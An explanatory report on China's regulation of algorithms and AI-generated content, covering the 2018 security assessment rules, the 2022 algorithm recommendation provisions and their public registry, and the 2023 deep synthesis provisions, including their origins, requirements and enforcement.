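# China's algorithm registry and deep synthesis rules, and how the generative AI measures built on them

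## The 2018 security assessment rule and its background

China governs public generative AI services largely through rules on internet services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of four such rules between 2018 and 2023. The first, the 2018 Assessment Provisions, took effect on 30 November 2018 and requires online services that can sway public opinion to assess their own security and report the result. Rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022 and created a public algorithm registry. Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-generated and AI-edited content, took effect in January 2023, and the Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023.

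Each rule reuses parts of the one before, and all four refer to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity" (services with public-opinion attributes, for short). Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and, under the later rules, also file their algorithms with the state. Both the phrase and the assessment come from rules on online content that never mention AI.

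### The regulator and its instruments

The CAC began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, which coordinated the policing of online content under the State Council, China's cabinet. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), the office merged in 2014 with the staff of a new Communist Party cybersecurity group chaired by Xi Jinping. In August 2014 the State Council authorised the office to manage online content and enforce the rules governing it. Since a restructuring in 2018, the CAC has formally sat under the party's Central Committee as a single institution with "two nameplates", one party and one state. It typically uses the state name when it makes rules or punishes companies. In 2022 its director was also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department.

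This has practical consequences for the companies the CAC regulates. The CAC does not publish the annual disclosure reports required of ordinary agencies, and nobody seems to know for certain whether a company can sue it. In 2019 a court held that Harbin's cyberspace office was not an administrative organ that could be sued, but in a 2020 case the Shanghai office appears not to have contested its status as a defendant.

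The CAC issues much of its regulation as departmental rules (部门规章), which are binding regulations that a ministry-level body issues alone or with other ministries. They rank below the legislature's statutes and the State Council's own regulations. The CAC's use of them is a little odd, since departmental rules are supposed to come from State Council agencies and the CAC is not formally one. The 2018 Assessment Provisions may not have even that rank. *Regulations on the Security Assessment of Internet-based information services* (2018), from the legal database China Justice Observer, classes them as "government policy".

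A rule's rank limits what a regulator can demand. Chinese administrative law separates a licence (许可) from a filing (备案). China Justice Observer's *Administrative Licensing Law* (2019), a summary of the statute, describes a licence as permission to engage in an activity, which an authority grants on application and after examination. Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市行政备案管理办法* (2010), the city's rules on filings, defines a filing as a process in which an authority requires people to submit materials about what they are doing and keeps the materials on record for later checks.

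The State Council's basic regulation on websites, translated by DigiChina as *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000), uses both licensing and filing. A commercial site needed a licence, and the telecommunications authority had 60 days to examine the application and could refuse it, with reasons. A non-commercial site only had to file its address, the details of the people responsible and a description of the service. If the papers were complete, the authority had to record them and issue a number. Running a commercial site without a licence could bring a fine of up to five times the unlawful income, while the operator of an unfiled site was first ordered to correct the violation, and the site was closed only if the operator refused. A non-commercial site still could not lawfully operate before filing, so the difference is less about timing than about whether an official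 can turn down a complete set of papers.

In practice, the distinction between a filing and a licence blurs. Wang (2023), in the law-journal article *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, counted about 110 statutes and 270 State Council regulations that deal with filings, and listed "filing-style licensing" among the abuses. The State Council had already tried to stop this in a 2012 decision cutting back approvals, *国务院关于第六批取消和调整行政审批项目的决定*, which forbade departments to create approval requirements by rule or document, openly or in disguise, without a basis in law or regulations. A regulator that works mainly through departmental rules therefore has good reason to require a report or a filing and to avoid the word "licence". Whether officials treat the filing as a licence anyway is a separate question, which comes up again with generative AI.

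### Toutiao and the missing editor-in-chief

Algorithms became a content problem for the party through Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), a news app that ByteDance launched in 2012. The app gave each user a personalised stream of stories, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), a study for the US think tank the Carnegie Endowment, follows the dispute through the state press.

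In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was a neutral platform that matched people with what interested them, vulgar or not. He said he had no wish to teach users values and rejected the suggestion that Toutiao needed an editor-in-chief. Earlier that year Xi had demanded that official media serve the party. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the party's flagship newspaper, ran an editorial arguing that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms, though it did not name Toutiao.

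The newspaper's website published three more articles on the subject on 18, 19 and 20 September 2017, this time mainly targeting Toutiao. The first, "Algorithms Cannot Be Allowed to Decide Content", blamed the spread of vulgar material on replacing human editors with algorithms. The second complained that personalised feeds shut readers in an "information cocoon", and the third discussed copyright and called on the government to improve its regulations. In December the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers. Two days later the app made a "New Era Channel", named after one of Xi's slogans, its default feed in place of social news. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently shut another ByteDance app, used for sharing jokes. Zhang publicly apologised and promised to bring the algorithms closer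 to national values.

Toutiao also gave ordinary grounds for complaint, including misleading medical advertisements and near-pornographic content. Sheehan thinks a different worry drove the later regulation. With newspapers and websites, the party could always find a person who had decided to feature a story, but Toutiao had handed that decision to software. The record fits this reading well, since the articles repeatedly discussed the editor-in-chief. It is a weaker explanation of the 2018 Assessment Provisions, which came seven months after the download block, because their text mentions neither recommendation nor algorithms, only "new technologies and new applications". Toutiao better explains why the CAC later wanted something more specific.

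### What the 2018 Assessment Provisions require

The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, jointly issued the provisions on 15 November 2018 (Sabio, 2018, *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services*). The provisions add a duty of self-inspection but, according to the foreword to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), put no new limits on what people may post or what services companies may offer.

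Article 2 determines who is covered, and Article 3 lists the five events that require a provider to carry out an assessment. Under Article 7, the deadline for the report depends on the event.

| Event | When the report is due |
| --- | --- |
| A service with public-opinion attributes goes online, or an existing service adds such a function | Before launch |
| New technology brings a major change in how a service works, and so in its public-opinion attributes | Before launch |
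| The user base grows markedly, with the same effect on those attributes | Within 30 working days |
| Unlawful or harmful information spreads, a sign that existing safeguards cannot easily contain it | Within 30 working days |
| The cyberspace office or police, at city level or above, demand an assessment in writing | Within 30 working days |

The first two rows matter most for what came later. A company has to finish the assessment and submit the report before it releases a new feature. Under the other three rows, growth, an incident or a letter from the authorities can each trigger another assessment.

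The provider may carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside body (Article 4). Article 5 lists eight things to examine. Some are organisational, such as whether the company has enough security staff and content reviewers for its service and handles complaints promptly. The company must also check users' real identities, log their accounts, times of use, network addresses and device hardware, and keep records of what they post. It must have ways of dealing with unlawful content in posts, comments, nicknames and chat group names. One item covers both protecting personal data and preventing "the risk of losing control over social mobilization". The last two items cover arrangements for giving technical and data support to the cyberspace regulator and to the police and state security organs.

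David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, concluded that the "security risks" come from internet users themselves, and that the rule aimed more at political safety for the party than at safety for users. Article 5 mostly supports this. Its data-protection and complaints items offer users some benefit, but most of the list concerns identifying people, recording what they do and stopping what they spread.

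If the assessment turns up a weakness, the provider has to fix it (Article 6). The provider then submits the finished report through a national online platform to the local cyberspace office and the police, who do a desk review. Under Article 8, they can ask for explanations and can order a fresh assessment if the report has gaps or the method was plainly unsuitable. Article 9 allows them to inspect the company on site where they think it necessary, in principle jointly and without disturbing normal business. Under Article 10, provincial or higher authorities bring in experts for services with relatively major risks. A provider that refuses to assess itself faces a public notice on the platform that its service carries security risks, followed by closer supervision (Article 13). The article sets no fine and leaves punishment for unlawful conduct to other laws.

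The 2018 Assessment Provisions do not provide for approval. Officials have no deadline for their review, and the rules as written do not require a provider that has submitted its report to wait for an answer before launching. The CAC had written a stricter procedure for news services a year earlier. Under the rules in DigiChina's *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017), a news provider first assessed a new technology itself and then had to ask the cyberspace authorities to do their own assessment within 45 working days. If they found risks for which the provider lacked safeguards, the provider could not use the technology until it had fixed them. The CAC could attach that power to the licence that news services already needed. The 2018 Assessment Provisions extended the self-assessment to a far larger group of companies and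 dropped the official assessment, while Article 16 left news services under the stricter rules.

### How far the public-opinion test reaches

Everything above depends on whether a service has public-opinion attributes, a term the 2018 Assessment Provisions never define. Article 2 gives examples: forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, communication groups, public accounts, short videos, live streaming, information sharing and mini-apps (small programs that run inside a larger app), plus "corresponding functions" in other services. A second clause covers any other service that offers a channel for expressing public opinion or can move the public to "specific activities". The Chinese verb (发动), which DigiChina translates as "incite", can also mean ordinary mobilising, and the clause does not require the activities to be unlawful, so a charity appeal would seem to fit.

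The provisions set no minimum number of users and do not exempt services where politics rarely comes up. A shop that lets customers post short videos has one of the listed functions. The second and third events in Article 3 depend on a "major change" in public-opinion attributes, which is hard to apply because the provisions give no way to measure those attributes. The 2017 news rules, by contrast, provided for a catalogue of technologies to guide companies. They also used a narrower phrase, "news and public opinion" attributes (新闻舆论属性), but the 2018 text dropped the word "news".

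A case from March 2021 suggests how the authorities used this latitude. The CAC and the police summoned 11 companies that, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens security assessment of voice software, apps involving 'deepfake' tech* (2021), had not completed security assessments for audio-chat services and for apps using deepfakes (realistic fake images or sound made with AI). Caixin's *Clubhouse Knockoffs, ‘Deepfakers’ Land on Cyber Regulator’s Radar* (2021) named Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Kuaishou and Xiaomi among them. The audio-chat apps were clear candidates for assessment because they copied Clubhouse, an American app that China had blocked the month before, after mainland users held discussions there about Xinjiang and Taiwan.

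The list also included the operator of Quyan, a photo editor, which is more surprising. Quyan had a face-swapping feature, and some users had put politicians and celebrities into clips that went viral. The risk to public opinion came from what the tool could make, and the clips could spread anywhere. If the test covers a face-swapping tool, it is hard to see how it could exclude a general-purpose chatbot or image generator.

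### From content rules to algorithm rules

The 2018 Assessment Provisions gave officials information about a company's safeguards but did not address the question Toutiao had raised about what an algorithm should show people. The CAC addressed it in a much broader rule on online content, which it signed on 15 December 2019 and brought into force on 1 March 2020. Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019), usually known in English as the content ecosystem provisions, sorts online material into three classes. It encourages some content, such as explanations of Xi Jinping Thought, and bans a list of illegal content. Between these is "adverse" content, such as clickbait headlines, celebrity scandal and sexual innuendo, which platforms must "prevent and resist".

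Two articles apply these classes to ranking and recommendation. In Hao's (2019) English version, *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*, Article 11 encourages platforms to show the approved material in prominent places, such as home pages, pop-up windows and lists of hot searches, and forbids adverse content there. Article 12 requires platforms that use personalised recommendation to build a model that meets the requirements of Articles 10 and 11, and to set up mechanisms for human intervention and user choice. This comes close to legally requiring the editor-in-chief whom Zhang had declined to appoint. The wording is also puzzling, because Article 11 only "encourages" platforms to promote approved content, while Article 12 requires their recommendation models to comply with Article 11. Platforms that breach Article 12 face a summons, a warning and an order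 to correct the fault, and in serious cases a suspension of updates.

As Sheehan points out, the provisions did not clarify what users' choice meant in practice. They also did not require a platform to report anything about how its algorithm worked. Article 23 mentioned deep learning, the technique behind deepfakes, but only to forbid using it for things that were already illegal.

A year later, the party's Central Committee called for dedicated rules in a five-year plan for building a "rule of law society", published on 7 December 2020. DigiChina's *Implementation Outline for the Construction of a Rule of Law Society (2020-2025)* (2020) translates part of the plan. Point 22 is a long list of internet legislation to write or revise, including an update of the 2000 website regulation and a new law on personal information. It also calls for rules on "algorithmic recommendations, deep fakes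 and other such new technology applications", but does not specify what they should contain.

Sheehan counts those few words as a success for the CAC, which had spent three years making itself the obvious regulator for both subjects and had now got them onto the Central Committee's agenda. When the CAC published its rules on recommendation algorithms in January 2022, it also issued a question-and-answer statement, carried by Qilu Evening News (2022). The first reason the CAC gave for the rules cited the outline's call to regulate algorithmic recommendation and deepfakes.

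## The 2022 recommendation rules and the algorithm registry

The CAC published a draft of the Recommendation Provisions on 27 August 2021. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) gives 26 September as the deadline for comments. The CAC issued the draft alone, but it issued the final text jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the State Administration for Market Regulation, China's main antitrust authority. The heads of all four bodies signed the final text on 31 December 2021, and the rules took effect on 1 March 2022.

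DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation that lists the changes from the draft, notes that the final version added a ban on using algorithms to obstruct competitors or monopolise a market (Article 15). DigiChina and Sheehan both think the ban came from the market regulator. The final version also added a ban on generating fake news and a duty to look after elderly users. It dropped a clause against "discriminatory or biased user tags", so Article 10 now only stops platforms from tagging users with keywords for unlawful or harmful material.

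### Five types of algorithm

Article 2 covers anyone in mainland China who uses "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide information to users online. The definition extends well beyond news feeds and lists five types of algorithm: generative or synthetic, personalised recommendation, ranking and selection, search filtering, and dispatching and decision-making. Dispatching includes the software that assigns orders to delivery riders.

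Generative algorithms head that list. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, a guide to filing for companies, Wang and Yang of the law firm Guantao describe them as algorithms that generate or edit text, images, speech or video, on their own or to assist a person. This description also fits ChatGPT, which came out eleven months after the four agencies signed the Provisions. The agencies were probably thinking of older kinds of synthetic content, since the words "artificial intelligence" appear nowhere in the text. Article 9 requires platforms to label unlabeled synthetic material before spreading it further, and Article 13 contains the fake news ban. Even so, on a plain reading, a public chatbot in China fell under these rules from March 2022, and the filing system already had a category for it.

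### What platforms must do

Article 6 requires platforms to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", the party's phrase for uplifting content. Article 11 requires them to set up manual intervention, a duty carried over from the 2019 content ecosystem provisions, and to feature approved material on front pages and in hot searches, ranked lists and pop-up windows. Article 14 forbids them to use algorithms to hide information or manipulate rankings to influence public opinion, so in effect any changes they make to trending topics must serve the state's purposes rather than their own.

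Article 17 gives users a right to opt out of personalisation. A platform must offer either an option not based on their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. The platform chooses which to offer, so it can comply with a feed that is still algorithmic but the same for everyone. Users can also select or delete the tags that a platform uses to target them, and a platform must give an explanation when an algorithm has a major influence on their rights.

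By the time the rules took effect, the large apps had added a switch to turn off algorithmic recommendations. CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a US think tank's translation of a 2022 Chinese commentary, describes a test of the switches on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping site Taobao. The commentator works in IT and was looking for the option, but still needed some time to find it in several major apps. The commentator suggests requiring platforms to get users' express permission before personalising anything, and also doubts that regulators can verify the regular algorithm checks that Article 8 requires. A recommendation algorithm's effects only show up in statistics on many users over a long time, while a single illegal post is enough to show that a platform's content review has failed.

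Article 20 requires platforms that dispatch work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay, hours and rewards. This is an unusual subject for a content regulator. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation into food delivery riders, whose apps allowed them so little time that they ran red lights and rode against traffic. Advisers who worked on the Provisions told Sheehan that the public outcry over the article had led to the clauses on workers. Article 21 bars platforms from using a customer's habits or preferences to impose unreasonably different prices or terms.

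Under Article 31, the authorities can fine a platform that denies users the right to switch off recommendations. Article 32 covers breaches of the provisions on content steering, workers' rights and price discrimination, but it sets no penalty and refers officials to other laws and rules. Article 20, which protects workers, therefore does little for a delivery rider unless another rule already punishes the same conduct.

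### How filing works

Only providers of services with public-opinion attributes have to file (Article 24). The Provisions reuse that phrase from 2018 without defining it, and practitioners read it broadly. Wang and Yang advise that any company offering information services to the public may meet the test. A Guangzhou city government guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, tells every company that serves users with recommendation algorithms to file, although a note in the same guide quotes Article 24 with the public-opinion condition included.

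Article 23 also provides for a system to grade providers by their public-opinion attributes, the kind of content, the number of users, the importance of the data and how far the algorithm interferes with what users do. The Provisions attach no consequences to a provider's grade.

To file, a provider uses the CAC's online system to enter its name, the form of its service, the field of application and the type of algorithm. It also submits the text it proposes to make public and a self-assessment report on the algorithm. The Guangzhou guide calls for two documents not listed in Article 24: a letter of commitment and a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security.

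| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First filing | Provider | 10 working days after the service starts |
| Response to the filing | CAC or provincial office | 30 working days after receiving the papers |
| Update of changed details | Provider | 10 working days after the change |
| Cancellation | Provider | 20 working days after the service ends |

The office must accept a complete filing, issue a number and publish the entry, and it must refuse an incomplete one and explain why (Article 25). As written, the rule does not let officials refuse a filing because they object to the algorithm, though regulators later took a broader view of their role with generative AI. Once the provider has a number, it must display it prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published entry (Article 26).

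A company that fails to file, or to display its filing number, first faces a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the violation. The authorities suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (up to about 15,000 US dollars at the time) only if it refuses or the case is serious. For a company the size of Tencent, the suspension is the bigger threat. Under Article 33, if a provider obtained its filing by hiding facts or submitting false material, the authorities cancel the filing and issue a warning or public criticism, and in serious cases add the same suspension and fine. They also cancel the filing of a provider that closes its service without telling them, or that loses its website or business licence over serious violations.

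A provider of a service with public-opinion attributes must report on its safeguards before launch and file its algorithm within ten working days afterwards. Article 27 requires a security assessment, separate from the filing, under existing state rules, and the 2018 Assessment Provisions require the provider to submit the assessment report before a new service goes online. Article 28 also lets the authorities assess an algorithm themselves and set a deadline for fixing any problems.

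### What the registry shows and hides

The filing system went online the day the Provisions took effect. According to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022), companies use it to file and to check on progress, and ordinary users can look up filings. The CAC published its first list on 12 August 2022. Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Published Algorithm List in the Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* records that the list contained 30 algorithms. Linklaters' *China’s first batch of algorithm filings revealed* counted 24 companies behind them and noted that every algorithm served consumers.

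The closest study of these filings is by Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*. A public entry usually ran to a single page with six short answers, under headings such as "Algorithm Fundamentals" and "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". Their main example is the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter. Weibo's entry amounts to a formula for how high a topic ranks:

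heat = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could more or less have guessed the formula. The formula omits how Weibo measures each of the three kinds of popularity, and over what period. It also has no term for the manual intervention that Article 11 requires on this kind of list.

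Some entries contain more detail. The video site Youku reproduces its filings on its website, in *优酷算法推荐服务公示*. Its search algorithm finds candidate videos by matching text and by comparing numerical representations from a neural network, then checks their relevance and spreads out similar results. An engineer would recognise this as a standard design but could not predict from the description which video would come first. Sheehan reports that Meituan claims in its entry for food delivery that its algorithm produces four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest, which riders could in principle test.

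The CAC collects much more than it publishes. Sheehan and Du learned this from a user manual on the registry's website, which contains screenshots of the forms that companies fill in. On one form, companies list the name and source of every open-source and self-built dataset used in training. They also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric data, such as faces or voices, or other personal information. They upload their security self-assessment as a PDF on another page. The manual gives only the titles of two more sections, one on the algorithm's strategy and one on its risks and how the company prevents them.

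Sheehan suspects that the self-assessment follows the 2018 Assessment Provisions, which is plausible given how much else the CAC reused, but the manual leaves this unclear. A company might upload anything from a cursory statement to a thorough study, and outsiders cannot tell which.

In August 2022 some observers thought the CAC had obtained the algorithms themselves. Interconnected's blog post *So which algorithms do the Chinese regulators have* called the list monumental because a major regulator had "gained access to the algorithms". Taipei Times (2022) was more careful, reporting that the public list contained no code and that it was unclear how much software the companies had revealed in private. Sheehan and Du conclude from the manual that regulators did not appear to have direct access to the algorithms or their code. That seems right for the filing system, which collects documents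 and descriptions. But Article 28 separately requires companies to give officials "technical, data, etc., support" during inspections, and the manual does not rule out that officials see more during those.

### Is the registry any use?

The public has learned little from the registry so far. Internet Governance Project's *Regulation of algorithmic regulation begins* (2022) found that the published entries disclosed little more than Facebook and YouTube already did about their own algorithms, though it added that the CAC held more detailed data and had the power to intervene. Sheehan and Du compare the entries with model cards, short documents in which developers describe what an AI model is for and how well it performs. Many model cards compare performance across demographic groups so that outsiders can look for bias. The Chinese registry leaves that kind of judgement to the government rather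 than the public.

Chinese lawyers have also criticised the filing system. Liu Tianlong's 2025 law article *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* argues that the legal nature of an algorithm filing is unsettled, that the limits of what companies must submit are unclear, and that the system lacks a proper mechanism for disclosure. In the old dispute over filings and licences, Liu wants the law to treat filing as a purely factual act, roughly a record that does not itself grant or remove any right.

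Officials may not have been able to use the information they received. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that CAC officials at one meeting showed little understanding of the technical details, so ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors and simplified language. Even a well-staffed regulator would struggle, because the developers of deep learning systems often cannot explain a particular output themselves.

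Sheehan and Du accept most of this but still defend the registry. They argue that before it existed, officials did not know what information they lacked. A rough picture of the country's influential algorithms shows the CAC where its information is thin and gives it "scaffolding" for further demands. They compare the registry with China's early attempts to control the internet and social media, which looked clumsy and which many people dismissed as futile until the state learned enough to tighten them.

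They made this prediction in December 2022, and it has held up well. The CAC added a separate filing process for technical supporters under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and by 2024 Sheehan was calling the registry a "cornerstone" of Chinese AI governance. But the defence is about what the state learns, so it does not answer the complaint that the public learns very little.

### Where the idea came from

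Sheehan traces the registry to two possible sources. The earliest public call for a registry that he found came from the legal scholar Liu Deliang in 2016. A student had died after receiving bogus medical treatment he found through an advertisement on Baidu, China's leading search engine. At a forum on the scandal, Liu proposed a registry that would include Baidu's search algorithm. He argued that without one, neither regulators nor the public could know whether the company had tampered with its results for money. In 2019 he called for companies to disclose their algorithms publicly so that society could monitor them.

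The other possible source is New York City, where a mayor's order required city agencies to disclose the algorithms they used to make decisions. An expert the CAC consulted on the Recommendation Provisions pointed to the resulting directory. The directory gives each algorithm's purpose, a basic account of how it works and sometimes the data behind it. One entry describes a model that assesses teachers by comparing their students' results with the model's projections. The public half of the Chinese registry looks quite similar, but it covers private companies rather than public agencies.

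The evidence for New York's influence is more direct, because it places the example in the consultations themselves, while Liu's proposal is only known to have come first. Neither account shows that the CAC would have acted differently without that influence. Chinese authorities already kept filing systems for construction projects, websites and much else, and the CAC had set one up for blockchains in 2019, so a filing system for algorithms was a small change. Publishing a description of each algorithm was a bigger one, and Liu or New York may have influenced that decision.

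### Enforcement and revision since 2022

In April 2022, weeks after the Provisions took effect, the CAC sent its provincial offices an order for a campaign on algorithm governance, which DigiChina translated as *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022). The CAC ran another campaign in 2024. MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025) reports that, by the CAC's own account, the 2024 campaign achieved some results but left problems, including poorly working functions and low-quality recommended content. In May 2025, the CAC promised closer oversight.

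In January 2026 the CAC turned to food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, online shopping, travel and ticketing, with a trial "negative list" of algorithmic practices it wanted to curb. Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) lists the targets as discriminatory allocation of orders, unfair pricing and excessive delivery penalties. These largely fall under Articles 20 and 21, for which the Provisions set no fine of their own. In May the CAC, assessing its own campaign, reported "tangible progress".

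After the first public list of 30 recommendation algorithms, Digital Policy Alert records a list of 39 dated 1 April 2023 and none later. The CAC may have published others that aren't in the database.

The CAC does not seem to have amended the Recommendation Provisions. Han Kun Law Offices' *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a survey from April, lists them as in force since March 2022 and mentions no revision. Changes may instead come through a higher-level regulation. On 3 July 2026 the CAC published a new draft revision of the State Council's 2000 regulation on websites, with comments due by 2 August. According to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026), the draft expands the regulation from 27 articles to 94 and absorbs duties from dozens of separate rules, including those on recommendation algorithms.

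The draft's new section on "intelligent information services" would forbid companies to force such services on users or to use algorithms to disrupt public opinion, according to the CAC's summary in the business newspaper Yicai (2026). It would also strengthen protection for platform workers. *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, adds that services with public-opinion attributes would still need a security assessment. These duties are now in departmental rules, and a State Council regulation would give them higher legal force. Article 8 of the draft, which the CAC published in full, would also require every internet information service to get approval from the telecommunications authority, whereas the 2000 regulation only requires non-commercial sites to file.

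## The deep synthesis rules of 2023

The Recommendation Provisions mainly govern how platforms select and rank content. The CAC regulates the creation of content separately, through the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which have been in force since 10 January 2023. These cover nearly everything an AI system can generate, including text, but they grew out of a narrower concern about face-swapping.

### From face swaps to generated content

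In February 2019 an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" (换脸哥) uploaded a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced the face of Athena Chu, a well-known actress, with that of another, Yang Mi. The clip went viral, and people argued about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of the technique. Within two days he took it down and apologised. As Sheehan recounts, a subcommittee of the legislature was revising the civil code at the time, and in April it proposed banning the use of information technology to fabricate a person's likeness in violation of their rights, saying that "some ministries" had raised the problem of face-swapping.

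At this stage deepfakes were largely a matter of private rights. That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and critics now raised concerns about misinformation as well as privacy. In November the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued rules on online audiovisual services. The rules banned using deep learning to create or spread fake news and required conspicuous labels on "false audiovisual information" made with it. Sheehan thinks they were probably a rushed response to Zao. Their timing fits that explanation, as does their vagueness about which applications they covered and how companies should label content.

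The CAC was also trying to learn about the technology. In early 2019 it had asked an industry alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content. Deepfakes were one of the committee's three subjects, and in January 2020 it began asking companies to describe their software for making or detecting them.

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and large games and video businesses, had commercial reasons to worry about this trend. In May 2020 its policy institute published a report calling "deepfake" an "amateur and unscientific" name for AI-generated content in general. The institute proposed "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead, described uses in entertainment, education and health care, and advised governments not to rush into regulation, though it acknowledged the risks of fraud, misinformation and election interference.

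Sheehan writes that the term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before Tencent's report. The Central Committee's outline of December 2020 still used "deepfakes", but the CAC's draft of January 2022 used Tencent's term. According to an article accompanying the regulation, the regulation answered the outline's call for action on deepfakes.

It is unclear how the term got from the report into the draft. Sheehan's summary of his study says that companies successfully nudged regulators towards it, but in the body he calls the process a mystery. Tencent's lobbyists may have pushed for the term, or officials may have picked it up once it was in circulation. He also suggests that officials may have widened the rule because the report showed them how much else the technology could do, but this is more speculative. The Recommendation Provisions, which the agencies signed four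 weeks before the draft appeared, already listed "generative or synthetic" algorithms as a type, so the CAC may have had a broad category in mind anyway. If Tencent did influence the scope, it got a milder name, but the rule also covered far more of its products.

### What counts as deep synthesis

The CAC issued the draft alone on 28 January 2022. DigiChina translated it as *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). The CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security issued the final text on 25 November 2022.

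Article 23 defines deep synthesis technology as the use of deep learning, virtual reality and other generative or synthetic algorithms to make text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes or other online information. It gives an open-ended list of examples in six groups. The first group is text, which includes writing passages, changing the style of a text, and "question-and-answer dialogues". Face generation and face-swapping are in the fourth. The other groups cover speech, music and other sounds, images without biometric features, and digital people or virtual scenes.

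OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the signing. Sheehan concludes that the rule technically covered such tools but did not anticipate how powerful or popular they would become. The rule's definition of deep synthesis clearly supports the first point, and its definition of training data supports the second. The Cyberspace Administration of China's Chinese text defines training data as "annotated or benchmark" datasets, but developers train large language models mostly on unannotated text. Read literally, the duty to manage training data therefore does not cover most of the data used to train a chatbot.

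The Provisions divide responsibility among providers, technical supporters and users. If one company builds a face-swapping model and another pays to use it in an app, the first is a technical supporter and the second is a provider. Anyone who uses the app to make or spread content is a user.

### Checking users, prompts and consent

Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number, an identity card number or the state's online identity service. Providers must not let unverified users publish information through their services. This duty also covers tools that a person might use alone, whereas the identity checks in the 2018 Assessment Provisions mostly concerned services where people post or talk to each other.

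Article 10 goes further by requiring providers to review both what users enter and what the system produces, either by technical means or by hand. The article does not limit this to published content, so a prompt typed into a chatbot is subject to review even if nobody else sees the answer. A provider must also keep logs and maintain a database of features for recognising illegal and "adverse" content, the latter being the middle category in the 2019 content ecosystem provisions. When it finds such content, it must act on it, report to the cyberspace authorities and discipline the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account.

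Article 6 bans providers and users of deep synthesis services from using them to make or spread fake news. Article 11 requires a provider to issue a correction and report the matter if it finds that someone has used its service to spread false information.

Article 14 addresses the problem that Face Change Bro had raised. Providers and technical supporters that offer tools for editing faces or voices must prompt users to tell the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. The article does not require companies to check that users did so, and a prompt would probably not have stopped a fan from putting Yang Mi into an old drama. For training data that contains personal information, Article 14 refers companies to the existing rules on protecting it.

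### Who must file and who must assess

Three articles extend the registry and the security assessment to synthetic content.

| Article | Who | Trigger | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | Providers and technical supporters | Offering a model, template or similar tool that can generate or edit faces, voices and other biometric information, or objects and scenes that may affect national security, the nation's image or the public interest | Security assessment, by the company itself or a professional body |
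| 19, first paragraph | Providers | Public-opinion attributes | Filing under the Recommendation Provisions |
| 19, second paragraph | Technical supporters | None stated | Filing "with reference to" the first paragraph |
| 20 | Providers | Launching a new product, application or function with public-opinion attributes | Security assessment under existing state rules |

Article 15 applies based on what a tool can make rather than on the public-opinion test. This suits a face-swapping photo editor much better than asking whether the editor is a channel for public opinion. Article 20 keeps the public-opinion test and in practice refers providers back to the 2018 Assessment Provisions.

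In AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), which reproduces a translation by China Law Translate, Article 19 omits the reference to the Recommendation Provisions from its first paragraph and adds providers to its second. A reader could conclude that deep synthesis has its own filing procedure and that every provider must file. In the Chinese text, only providers with public-opinion attributes must file, and they use the existing procedure. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* gives the cross-reference correctly.

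The main change was in the second paragraph, which extended the registry to technical supporters. Before it, a company that sold a model to other businesses and had no public service of its own could reasonably have thought the registry did not apply to it. The Chinese text leaves unclear whether "with reference to" (参照) carries over the public-opinion condition or only the procedure.

On the first public list, the speech technology company iFlytek appears as both a service provider, with a voice recognition algorithm, and a technical supporter, with its large language model, Spark (Zhang, 2023, *China Unveils First List of 41 Registered Deep Synthesis Algorithms*). The provider entries mainly concern apps for individuals, while the supporter entries mostly concern services for businesses. A company that runs its own app on its own model and also sells access to the model may therefore need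 to file in both roles.

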